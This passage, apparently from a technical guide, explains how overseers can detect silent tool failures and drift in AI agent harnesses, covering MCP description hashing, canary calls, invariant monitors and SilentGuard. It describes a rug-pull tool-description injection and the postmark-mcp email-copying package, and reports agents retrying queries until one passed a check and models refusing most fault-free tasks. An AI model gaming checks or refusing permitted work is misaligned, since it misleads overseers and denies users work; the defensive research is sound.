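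That rejection matters because the option is itself a parameter, and a server that ignores it will perform the action. In *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service to only validate the API call?* (Maia, 2021), a developer reported that his calls still changed live advertising data after he set a validation-only option in his code. He may have set the option in the wrong place, but an overseer could make the same mistake. The first dry run should therefore request a harmless change in a test account, and the overseer should confirm that nothing changed.

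A sandbox, a separate copy of the system with no real customers or money, allows fuller tests. *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes tools for companies and tests them with an agent in a sandbox. The program first fetches real values, such as existing user IDs, because invented ones often return empty results. If a tool changes data, the program then queries the service to check that the change happened. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works.

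Reading back what a tool wrote is useful because a success message shows only that the tool reported success. Suppose the library has a tool called `reserve_book`, which reserves a book and emails the borrower. An overseer could test it as follows:

1. Create a test borrower with an email address that the library controls, and record the borrower's current reservations.
2. Have the agent reserve a particular book for collection on a particular date.
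3. Look up the reservation in the library's own database, and check the book, the date and the borrower. Check also that there is only one new reservation and only one email.
4. If the developer describes the tool as safe to repeat, make the same call again and check that there is still only one reservation.
5. Cancel the reservation and confirm that it is gone.

The lookup should use a different route from the tool where possible. If `reserve_book` stored the wrong date but its companion tool displayed the requested one, a lookup through the companion would not reveal the error.

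A sandbox may run an older release than the live system or hold data from before a migration. So after the sandbox tests, the overseer could try one small, reversible action on the live tool, such as paying the minimum amount to an account the organization owns and then refunding it. *Contract Test* advises anyone who must test against a live outside service to tell its supplier first. For an action that nobody can reverse or rehearse, the safest trial is the first call that a user actually wants, with a person approving it and checking its effects before the agent makes another.

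Reading back reveals effects only in the places the overseer checks. By checking the database, the overseer would find a second reservation, but not a copy of the borrower's details on another company's server. If the tool runs on the overseer's machines, recording its network traffic during the test may reveal such a transfer. If the vendor hosts the tool, the recording would show what the agent sent to the vendor but not where the vendor sent it next.

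## Watching for changes after the tool is in use

Trial calls show how a tool behaves on the day of the test. To notice later changes, an overseer has to save the tool's description or a set of calls with known answers from that day. Comparing descriptions takes almost no effort, but it reveals only changes that the developer has written down. Repeating the calls takes more work and can also reveal undocumented changes in behavior.

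### Saving and comparing descriptions

The harness can detect changes to a tool's description by hashing the description when someone approves the tool and again whenever it fetches the description. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the text produces a different string, so the harness can compare two hashes instead of two long documents. The overseer should also keep the full text, because a hash doesn't show what changed.

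The hash should cover everything that can affect the model or the harness: the tool's name, title, description, input and output schemas, and labels such as "read-only". It should also come from the copy of these fields that the agent receives. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions, so a list that the overseer fetches separately could differ from the agent's.

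The specification recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order but doesn't require it, so a single hash of the whole list could change even when no tool has. Hashing each tool separately, with its fields in a fixed order, avoids this false alarm. Long lists cause another because they arrive in several pages. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that a change between two fetches can leave duplicates or gaps. If a tool seems to have disappeared, the harness should fetch the whole list again before raising an alarm.

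### Compatible and breaking changes

When a hash changes, someone has to decide whether the change matters. Programmers describe a change as breaking if calls that used to work may now fail or get a different answer, and compatible if old calls keep working as before. The table applies this distinction to `count_records`.

| Change to the description | Effect on old calls |
|---|---|
| A new optional filter, `branch` | Compatible |
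| A new name for `language`, `lang` | Breaking |
| `language` becomes mandatory | Breaking |
| `language` accepts only codes such as "pol" | Breaking |
| The result gains a field with the catalog's date | Usually compatible |
| "Match all the filters" becomes "match any of the filters" | Breaking if the code changed too, but the schema looks the same |

Programs can do much of this sorting. *AutoGuard* (Lercher, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) presents one for developers of web APIs, the interfaces through which programs use web services. When a developer proposes a code change, AutoGuard generates descriptions of the API from the old and new code in a standard format called OpenAPI. Another program, OpenAPI-diff, compares the descriptions and labels the differences as breaking or non-breaking. If it finds a breaking change, AutoGuard fails the automatic check on the proposal, so the developers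 see the problem before release. In the paper's example, a developer makes a customer's email address mandatory, which could break programs that leave it out.

AutoGuard can compare only what its descriptions contain. In a test on seven projects, its description generator found every operation but only 69% of the parameters. AutoGuard would miss a change to a parameter that is absent from both descriptions. Lercher and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAPI descriptions don't capture changes in meaning, such as a new rule about which parameters depend on each other. AutoGuard needs source code that uses a particular Java framework, but an overseer who has saved two OpenAPI descriptions of a hosted service can run OpenAPI-diff on them directly.

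Testing behavior doesn't reliably catch breaking changes either. *BreakGuard* (2026) uses language models to write tests of the library functions that a program relies on. The tests have to pass on the old version of the library, so a failure on the new version suggests a breaking change. Of 89 updates known to break something, GPT-4o's tests caught the most, at 27 (30.3%), while GPT-OSS's tests caught at most 10.

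### Changes that matter only to a model

A change that doesn't break ordinary programs can still affect an agent, because the model reads the tool descriptions each time it chooses a call. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* measured this on 300 tasks with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, using changes that didn't alter what the tools do. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when the descriptions contained outdated examples or marketing language, and by 0.7 points when parameters were renamed or reordered. It fell by 4.7 points when a second tool with a similar description appeared beside the right one.

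The first two losses amount to about four and two tasks, so they may be noise. The third is more interesting because AutoGuard treats a new operation as a non-breaking change. These results come from one small model and artificial changes. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.5 points on 200 other tasks, although those tests combined all three kinds of change and made them more severe.

Small edits to tool descriptions can also greatly shift which tools a model prefers, according to a study by Faghih and colleagues cited in the same paper. Suppose a book supplier rewrites the description of its own search tool to call it "the most complete catalog available". The library's agent might then stop using `count_records`, even though that tool's hash hasn't changed. An overseer should therefore watch the whole set of tools and, after any change in wording, rerun a few typical tasks to see whether the agent still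 makes the same calls.

### What providers announce

Saved descriptions are useful even if the provider never mentions a change. Some providers do signal changes, which helps but has limits.

| Signal | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The developer has labeled a new release | Whether old calls still work |
| Deprecation header | The date from which the provider advises against use | What will change |
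| Sunset header | The date after which the service will probably stop responding | Any change before that date |
| MCP list-changed notice | The list of tools has changed | Which tool changed, or how |
| MCP freshness time | How long a client may reuse the list | Whether the list has changed in the meantime |

None of these signals would reveal a change in behavior that the provider made without announcing it.

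#### Version numbers

Under semantic versioning, a common convention, developers raise the first part of a version number, for example from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0, when a change may break old calls. *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) compared version numbers with the changes made to 3,075 web APIs. In her doctoral thesis, Serbout reports that APIs claiming to follow the convention often broke its basic rules. She also found that breaking changes were 2.44 times as frequent as non-breaking ones, though many looked minor.

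Other developers don't use version numbers to indicate compatibility. *How Are Web APIs Versioned in Practice?* found more than 50 formats for version identifiers among 603,293 API specifications. Some formats give a release date, and others show whether a release is stable or a preview. An overseer therefore has to find out what a provider's identifiers mean before relying on them.

An MCP tool has no version field. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers should identify themselves in each result, so the harness can log the version each server reports. But that version covers the whole server, and its developer may forget to update it. It also won't change when a vendor alters the service behind the server. The July 2026 specification introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it, but this doesn't apply to a server's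 tools, which its owner can still rename without notice.

#### Deprecation and Sunset headers

The Deprecation HTTP header is a line of information sent with a web service's response. It gives the date when a resource, such as a web address, became or will become deprecated. Dalal and Wilde (2025), in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field*, specify that the header does not signal any change in how the resource works. After that date, however, developers must no longer assume its behavior will stay the same, so an overseer could run canary calls more often.

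The Sunset header gives the date after which a resource will probably stop responding. Wilde (2019), in *The Sunset HTTP Header Field*, advises treating the date as a hint, because the provider may change or withdraw it. After that date, calls will probably return errors or be redirected. These failures are usually easier to notice than the silent ones that could occur earlier.

Few providers seem to use the Sunset header. API Evangelist's *Sunset* counts six that declare it across 787 published specification files, although others may send it without declaring it. Even if a vendor sends either header, the agent's harness may never receive it, because the code that wraps the service as a tool gets the response first and may pass on only the data. An overseer who controls this code can have it log both headers.

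#### MCP's change notices

To receive notices about tools, a client has to open a stream and request them. The server replies with the kinds of notice it has agreed to send, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), and the client should check that these include tool changes. A server that offers these notices should send one when its tool list changes, but the specification doesn't strictly require it. The notice doesn't include details of the change, so the harness still has to fetch the new list and compare it with the saved one.

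A client might not receive a notice of a tool change if the stream breaks or the developer forgets to send it. After a break, the client has to subscribe again, and it should also fetch the tool list in case something changed while it was disconnected. According to *Notifications*, Model Context Protocol's guide for its TypeScript software kit, developers have to send the notice themselves when the tools change for a reason the kit can't detect.

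Some clients have also ignored notices that the tool list has changed. A user reported on the Cursor forum that Cursor's command-line agent did not fetch the new list until the session restarted, and that Claude Code behaved the same way. The discussion refers to the previous version of the specification, so the companies may have fixed this since. An overseer can test for the problem by adding a harmless tool to a test server during a session and checking whether the agent can call it.

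#### MCP's freshness time

The final July 2026 specification requires every tool list to have a freshness time, `ttlMs`, in milliseconds. Once this time runs out, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. A list-changed notice overrides the freshness time. A client may also fetch the list early if it suspects a change, for example after an unexpected error about parameters, but a silent failure would not give it a reason to do so.

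A value of zero means the list is stale immediately. The official Python kit uses zero unless the developer chooses another value, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so ignoring the setting causes extra fetches but not outdated lists. The kit also treats any value above 24 hours as 24 hours. This limits a risk McCaffrey describes, in which a malicious or badly configured server sets a very long freshness time.

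When a client can't fetch a new list, the Python kit reports the error instead of reusing the expired list, which is safer for detecting drift. Even after a successful fetch, the model may keep using an old description that the harness put in its context at the start of a long session, unless the harness also updates the context.

### Deliberate changes after approval

In a rug pull, the owner of a server offers a harmless tool, waits until people have approved it and then makes it harmful. The owner might change the tool's description, for instance by adding an instruction to send private files with each query. A hash of the description saved at approval would expose this change. The harness should then block the tool until a person has read and approved the new text.

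The owner can also leave the description alone and change the code. In September 2025, Koi Security reported such a case in `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so neither the agent nor the user would have noticed a problem from the results.

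A hash of the description misses this kind of change because the description is only text that the server returns when a client asks for its tools. The overseer compares the hash of that text with a saved value, but separate code carries out the calls, and changing that code doesn't change the hash. The hash would also miss the change in the library's migrated `language` filter.

If a tool runs on the overseer's own machines, the overseer can solve this by hashing the installed package too and turning off automatic updates. Someone can then compare the code with the description again before installing a new version. A hosted tool has no package for the overseer to hash. Its server could publish a hash of its code, but a dishonest owner could keep publishing the old hash after changing the code.

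### Canary calls

To detect when a tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't, the overseer can use canary calls, which have a known right answer and which a program repeats on a schedule. The answer has to stay the same as long as the tool works. The total number of Polish astronomy books would be a poor choice, because the library keeps buying books.

The library could instead add the eight test books from its earlier trial calls to the live catalog, under an invented subject. The correct count for Polish is still 3. A count of 8 would be a sign of a dropped filter, and a count of 2 would be a sign of a filter on the cataloger's language.

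An overseer usually can't add data to a vendor's service. The canary can then be a query whose answer should no longer change, such as one for the exchange rate on a past date. The overseer can also use as a canary a repeated metamorphic test, such as the comparison of Polish and German books, which still works however many books the library buys.

#### How many calls to make

If a fault affects every call, the first canary call after the change will detect it. Intermittent faults take longer to detect. Since the July release, the Model Context Protocol has allowed any copy of a server to answer any request. If a provider runs 25 copies and installs a faulty update on one of them, about 4% of answers may be wrong.

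Let p be the share of wrong answers and n the number of canary calls. If the calls are independent and every wrong answer is recognizable, the probability of seeing at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.04 and 20 calls a day, the probability of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%, after one day and 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or 91%, after three. Reaching 95% takes 74 calls. One day without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the tool still works. Even if 13% of answers were wrong, all 20 calls in a day would return the right answer about 6% of the time.

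Detection is slower if some wrong answers look right, which could happen if the program checks only whether a count is within a plausible range. If the canary detects only half of the wrong answers, p is effectively 0.02, and the probabilities fall to 33% after one day and 70% after three.

The calls may also not be independent. If they all go through a connection that always reaches the same copy of the server, 20 calls are no better than one, and the chance of finding the fault is 4%. Calls made at different times over new connections are less likely to all reach the same copy.

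A fault may instead affect only particular questions, such as those about a few rare languages. Repeating one question will then find the fault either every time or never. If the fault affects 4% of all possible questions, 20 different questions chosen at random still have a 56% chance of including an affected one. Asking the same 20 questions the next day would add nothing, so the 91% chance over three days requires new questions each day.

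#### When to raise an alarm

Canary calls sometimes fail even though the tool hasn't changed, for example because someone edited a test record by mistake. Suppose this happens in 0.5% of calls. The table compares two alarm rules over three days, or 60 calls.

| Rule | Probability of an alarm if the tool hasn't changed | Probability of an alarm if 4% of answers become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 26% | 94% |
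| At least two failures | 4% | 76% |

The second rule causes far fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. A compromise is to make 100 more calls immediately after the first failure. On average, these would produce four or five failures if 4% of answers had become wrong, but only one failure in every two batches if the tool hadn't changed. Repeating the failed call just once would usually miss an intermittent fault.

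Canary calls are harder for a dishonest server to recognize if they use the agent's credentials and vary in timing and in the questions they ask. They can still miss side effects, such as the secret copies that `postmark-mcp` sent.

The right number of canary calls also depends on how much the agent uses the tool. Suppose it makes 500 calls a day, which is 25 for each canary call. If 4% of answers are wrong, the first canary failure comes after 25 canary calls on average, by which time the agent has made 625 calls and received 25 wrong answers. A rarer fault takes longer to find but produces fewer wrong answers a day, so the agent still receives 25 on average before the first canary failure. Doubling the number of canary calls would halve this average, but the agent could still use wrong answers before a canary call failed.

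## Checking each result as it comes back

The harness can check every result before the model reads it, which catches some wrong answers sooner than a canary call would. Each check tests an invariant, a property that results must have if the tool works as described. The checks that need the least computation look only at a result's format, and the strongest make extra calls to the tool.

### Schema validation

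Checking a result against the tool's output schema takes almost no time and catches some mismatches. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that the MCP server in Apple's programming software declared an output schema but returned no structured data.

A result can fit the schema and still be wrong. *SATORI* gives the example of a response from the business directory Yelp, where a program that checked only the schema would accept a latitude above 90 degrees or a country code with three letters instead of two.

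Correct results can also fail the check. A Model Context Protocol proposal lets servers return a bare list or number where they once had to return an object with named fields, and it includes a warning that older clients may reject such results. If many results start to fail after a server update, the overseer should first find out whether the client is out of date.

### Comparing the result with the request

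Many results repeat part of the request. If an agent asks about one flight and the result has a different flight number, a simple comparison shows the error.

Lists of records allow more thorough checks. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, a harness that checks whether every record in a list meets the filter, whether any record appears twice, and whether the length of the list matches the reported total. A German title in a list of Polish books would fail the first check. But a harness can't detect a missing record just by inspecting the ones the tool returned.

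SilentGuard also checks each request against the service's published parameters and stops any call that uses a parameter not listed there. In the SilentGuard study, ten of 15 public research services, such as gene and literature databases, returned the unfiltered count without an error when sent a plausible but wrong filter name. One of these counts was 691 times too large. The parameter check would have stopped these calls, but it can't catch a typo in a filter's value, which caused three services to silently drop the filter.

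### Learning checks from past results

People can write a few checks by hand, but a program can derive many more from past results. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known program of this kind, Daikon, which was designed for ordinary software. Daikon records the values of variables while a program runs and tests them for 75 kinds of possible property, such as "x is never zero" or "y = ax + b". It then reports the properties that held every time.

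In one example, a program stores a stack in a fixed-size array. Daikon correctly found that the index of the top item is always between −1, which means the stack is empty, and the last index of the array. It also reported that no item on the stack is ever null, which was true only because the test program never put a null value there.

Daikon also estimates how likely each pattern is to arise by chance and drops those that could easily be coincidences. That doesn't help if all the recorded runs have the same gap, as with the null values.

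Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) found in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* that detected invariants often hold only for the observed runs. Two of them judged invariants from real Java projects without knowing which program had produced each one. Of 50 invariants from Daikon, 38 (76%) held only for the observed runs. Their own program, Oca, has a language model read the source code and propose invariants, then discards any that fail while the project's tests run. Of 50 invariants from Oca, 9 (18%) held only for the observed runs.

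For a hosted tool, a model can work from the documentation instead. *SATORI* does this for web services and reached an F1 score of 74.3%. AGORA+, which applies Daikon to recorded requests and responses, scored 69.3% on the same kinds of property. Together they found 90% of the properties in a hand-labeled set, so it is worth using both the documentation and the recordings.

As *MASTOR* points out, AGORA+ can learn only from the behavior in its recordings. If a tool was already returning wrong results during recording, a learned check may treat the fault as normal. Learned checks are therefore better at detecting drift than at detecting a description that was wrong from the start.

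#### What documentation and past calls each contribute

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) compared these sources on 100 simulated tools. Language models had to infer what information an agent needs before calling each tool (its preconditions) and what the call makes available (its effects). Given schemas or documentation, the models' average F1 score was 99% to 100% for preconditions but only 77% to 80% for effects.

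The documentation for a calendar search may describe its output as a list of events without mentioning that it includes the event identifier the next tool needs. A record of a real call shows the identifier. Claude Opus 4.8's inferences pointed to the right next tool in 84.1% of steps when it worked from documentation, and in every step when it worked from records of past calls.

These records came from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so ordinary logs would probably help less. Babu and Iyer used the inferences to choose which tools to show an agent, but a harness could also use them to check results. A calendar search that returned events without identifiers would then fail the check.

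### Outcome Monitors

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) apply Daikon's approach to agents' tools. Their program derives rules from fault-free runs and keeps only those that held in every sample. Most kinds of rule also need a minimum number of samples.

| Rule | Minimum evidence | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| A field is present and has its usual type | None specified | A temperature arrives as text |
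| A field repeats an argument | 2 calls | The result is for another flight |
| A number is positive | 3 results | A price is negative |
| A category has a value seen before | 4 results, with at most 8 different values | A currency is unknown |
| One number is a linear function of another | 4 results, with at least 3 different values | A cart's subtotal doesn't fit its number of items |
| One date is no later than another | 2 results | A hotel guest leaves before arriving |

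These minimums are low. A cart's subtotal is a linear function of the number of items only if every added item costs the same, so four past carts could easily fit a rule that the fifth breaks. SilentGuard's designers estimate that a rule that held in *n* past results has a false-alarm rate of 1/(*n* + 2), which is 17% after four results and falls to 1% only after 98.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules did better than this in practice. On the harder tasks in ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of tool faults, the rules flagged 79.6% of the results with silent faults and only 1.39% of the correct ones. The test tasks were separate from those used to derive the rules. An earlier version that checked only schemas flagged 55% of the faults and 18% of the correct results.

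#### Why agents completed more tasks

When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged but adds a notice that identifies the broken rule and lists tools that could do the same step. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this with four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In 62 cases a model succeeded only with the monitor, and in 7 only without it. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 completed tasks to 20.

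The gain came from the list of alternative tools. In a follow-up experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every result, faulty or not. Two DeepSeek models completed 43 of 114 runs when the warning included the list, 30 when it didn't, and 29 when there was no warning.

In other experiments, a notice that named the broken rule worked no better than a general warning, and delaying the warning until the next result made no clear difference. These experiments were too small to rule out effects smaller than about 18 percentage points.

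The rise from 10.9% to 28.1% is therefore weak evidence that detecting the faults helped. The agents may mainly have needed to know which tools could replace each other, since no tool description in the benchmark named a substitute. The checks did reduce the number of warnings per model from about 600 to between 80 and 91.

#### Unfamiliar faults

Simple rules can often catch the kinds of faults in ToolMaze, such as negative prices. For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah used eight kinds of faults based on published reports of real incidents. The person who wrote these faults had not seen the monitor's rules, and detection fell to about 46%.

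In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the monitor flagged 83% of faults that changed structured values, such as a status, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. It missed all eight results that had been cut short. Its notices didn't raise the completion rate, though agents already completed about two thirds of these tasks without them.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also derived rules for 427 public tools from recorded responses, without adding any faults. The rules flagged 0.80% of the responses set aside for testing. Some of the flagged responses were real silent failures. For example, a flight service reported success but returned an error message about an invalid airport code. The researchers did not review every flag, so it is unclear how many were false alarms.

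### What an alarm means

A false-alarm rate of 1.39% doesn't mean that 98.61% of alarms are true. It is the share of correct results that the monitor flags. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common faults are. If π is the share of results that are faulty, *s* the share of faulty results that the check flags and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

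Suppose 1% of 10,000 results are faulty. The monitor flags about 80 of the 100 faulty results and 138 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 37% of its alarms are true. If 10% of results are faulty, about 86% of its alarms are true. The table also covers rarer faults and weaker checks, assuming the monitor's false-alarm rate stays the same for unfamiliar faults.

| Check | True alarms if 0.1% of results are faulty | If 1% are | If 10% are |
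|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome Monitors, ToolMaze faults | 5% | 37% | 86% |
| Outcome Monitors, unfamiliar faults | 3% | 25% | 79% |
| Schemas only | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |

Even 37% is well above the roughly 2% for agents' own complaints in Kraishan's study at the same fault rate, though the two studies used different faults.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If they were independent, 24% of fault-free runs with 20 tool results would contain at least one. But they may cluster, since all the flags on the recorded public responses came from 54 of the 427 tools. A second alarm from the same rule on the same tool adds little evidence of a fault, because the rule itself may be wrong.

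Averages can also hide a kind of fault that the check almost never catches. In SilentGuard's test on an agent that counted records, the rules from Outcome Monitors fired in 3.5% of runs with a silently wrong count and 6.2% of runs with no fault. A wrong count usually breaks no rule, so finding the error takes another tool call.

### Exact checks that make extra calls

An exact check tests an invariant that, under stated assumptions, holds for every correct tool of a given kind. SilentGuard's main exact check compares related calls while the agent is working, a technique called metamorphic testing.

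Suppose the library has 120 books about comets, of which 45 are in Polish. Every comet book is either in Polish or not, so the two groups must add up to the total. If A is the set of comet books, B the set of Polish books and N the number of records in a set, then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

or 45 + 75 = 120. This is the count identity. When the agent asks for the number of Polish comet books, the harness makes the other two calls and checks the sum.

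If the server ignores the language filter, the first two calls both return 120. Their sum is 240, not 120, so the check fails. A server that ignores the filter can pass only if N(A) + N(A) = N(A), which means there are no comet books.

The identity also fails if the server returns records that match any of the filters instead of all of them. Each comet book then appears in both of the first two counts and every other book appears in one of them, so the sum is 120 plus the size of the whole catalog.

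When a question has more than one filter, the harness has to repeat the check for each one, which takes two extra calls per filter. In a SilentGuard test on 36 questions with two or three filters, checking only the last filter caught 88.0% of faulty results, while checking every filter caught 97.2%. Stopping at the first failure reduced the average number of extra calls for a faulty result from 5.2 to 2.3 without missing more faults. Correct results still needed 5.2 extra calls on average.

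#### When the identity gives the wrong verdict

The identity can fail when the count is right and hold when it is wrong, as the last four rows show.

| Situation | Polish | Not Polish | All comet books | Identity | Count of Polish books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 45 | 75 | 120 | Holds | Right |
| The server ignores the language filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails | Wrong |
| Five books have no recorded language | 45 | 70 | 120 | Fails | Right |
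| The server ignores "not" | 45 | 45 | 120 | Fails | Right |
| Someone adds a book before the last call | 45 | 75 | 121 | Fails | Right |
| The filter uses the cataloger's language | 40 | 80 | 120 | Holds | Wrong |

In many databases, a record with no language matches neither "Polish" nor "not Polish". If the tool can search for missing values, the harness can count those records as a third group, so that 45 + 70 + 5 = 120. SilentGuard doesn't do this. If the counts disagree because the catalog changed between calls, repeating all three will usually remove the mismatch. Repeating them may not help if the service only estimates its totals.

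Errors that preserve the identity are more dangerous because the check doesn't detect them. The filter on the cataloger's language is one example. SilentGuard reports another, in which a simulated server matched word stems instead of exact values. It returned a wrong count for 32 of 36 questions, and the identity held every time. A dishonest server could also return false numbers that add up. To catch such errors, the overseer needs another source for the same data.

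#### The value-swap check

The count identity requires a search for books that are *not* in Polish, which `count_records` doesn't support. The harness can instead repeat the call with another language. If both counts are 120, the tool may be ignoring the language filter. Two languages can have the same number of books by coincidence, so the harness should try a third before raising an alarm.

This value-swap check caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that the ten research services had ignored. It needs only one extra call. But it detects only filters that have no effect, so it would also miss one that filters by the cataloger's language.

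A changing catalog can cause false alarms with the count identity and can also hide faults from the value-swap check. In a test with iNaturalist, a service that collects wildlife sightings, the server ignored dates in the wrong format. Four wrong counts passed the check because the total had changed slightly between the two calls. A harness should therefore treat nearly equal counts as suspicious too.

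#### Where exact checks are possible

SilentGuard's designers read the documentation of 13 public services and judged that 61 of 84 operations allowed at least one exact check. The value-swap check suited 56 operations, the check on returned records 47, and the count identity 25. Most operations that look up a single item by its ID allowed none of these checks. The share of operations that allow an exact check would probably be lower for poorly documented tools.

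If its assumptions hold, an exact check never flags a correct result, so every alarm indicates a real fault, however rare faults are. There is still limited evidence that those assumptions hold for real services. In one test, the identity held for all 49 correct counts, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if only 1% of results were faulty. An overseer should therefore test the identity on many results known to be correct before relying on it for a particular tool.

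## Deciding what happens when a check fails

Suppose the library's agent asks how many comet books are in Polish, and the harness finds that the counts don't add up. The harness can pass the number on with a warning, let the agent answer that the number can't be determined, or remove the number from the result. It can also repeat the call, suggest another tool, or ask the agent to correct the call. If the fault lies in the tool's description, someone also has to correct the description, or the agent will make the same call next time.

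A harness can combine these responses. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of agent errors and sorts the remedies into handling the error locally, controlling how the task continues, and recovering an earlier state. An overseer may need all three, because the agent may have put a wrong count in a report before any check failed.

### Silent failures in public services

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, the study that introduced SilentGuard, compares most of these responses directly. The study first tested 15 public research services with faulty requests and found that 11 failed silently in at least one way.

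| Fault in the request | Services that failed silently |
|---|---|
| A plausible but wrong filter name | 10 of 15 |
| More records per page than the service allows | 6 of 14 |
| A typo in a filter's value | 3 of 14 |

Some of the wrong counts were believable, such as iNaturalist's 18,185 wildlife sightings instead of 11,212.

### Warning, abstaining and withholding

The researchers then built a catalog of 400 records and asked agents how many met two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a count, so the agents couldn't look for records that didn't belong. In most runs, the catalog had one of six silent faults, such as dropping the last filter or joining the filters with "or" instead of "and". The fault affected every call, so repeating a query gave the same wrong number.

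The table shows average results for seven open-weight models. Any check mentioned is the count identity, which compares the agent's count with the counts from related calls.

| Response | Wrong with a fault | Correct with a fault | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| A checklist for inspecting results, in the prompt | 72.3% | 16.2% | 84.1% |
| The agent has to run the check itself | 56.2% | 14.2% | 76.6% |
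| The harness runs the check and warns the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| The same warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| The harness withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

In the remaining runs, the agent gave no count or said that it couldn't be determined.

The warning alone made little difference, although the agents took some notice of it. With an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. Permission to abstain helped much more, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the prompt gave the same permission but no check was run, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so the agents needed evidence of a fault as well as permission.

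SilentGuard leaves fewer decisions to the model. When a count fails the check, the harness repeats the call once. If the new count also fails, the harness removes it from the result and tells the agent not to guess. From then on, it accepts only a count that has passed the check as the agent's answer. After rejecting two answers, it replies for the agent that the count can't be determined.

Removing a failed count from the agent's view matters. When the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept trying other queries until one passed, then reported that query's count.

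#### A model as judge

Many developers would use a second model to judge each result. The SilentGuard study tested one such judge with and without access to the results of the harness's extra calls. In some runs the agent received the judge's verdict only as advice, and in others the harness withheld any count the judge flagged as suspect. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| What the judge saw | Judge advises | Harness withholds |
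|---|---|---|
| Only the task, the request and the result | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The results of the extra calls as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra calls, the judge had nothing to compare the count with, so letting it block results was useless. With the extra calls, it flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault, but when it could only advise, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those cases. The judge also flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs. The harness can compare the sums without a judge, which is faster and left fewer wrong answers.

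#### Frontier models

The researchers later ran the same test on three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, the flagship, and Luna, the low-cost version. The table again shows wrong answers.

| Model | No response | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
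| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without help but responded best to a warning. However, warnings reduced the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, or to 78.7% when the models were also allowed to abstain. Average accuracy on these tasks was 98.1% when the harness withheld failed counts. When the models had to run the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers but solved only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks, apparently because they refused most of them.

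These results come from one company's models. The tests ran on an internal platform at Genentech, whose policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. With a fault present, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from runs where the server ignored "not", which makes the identity fail even when the agent's own count is right.

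Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. Withholding is better than doing nothing if λ is greater than the correct answers lost divided by the wrong answers avoided:

λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.2.

By this measure, withholding is worthwhile even if a wrong count does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. But the researchers designed the check with these six faults in mind. After finalizing the method, they wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. At those rates, withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong count does at least about half as much harm as a correct one does good. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that left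 the identity intact.

Withholding had a greater downside when the agent had to list the matching records. On new faults, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct ones fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. Withholding would be worthwhile only if a wrong list did at least about twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

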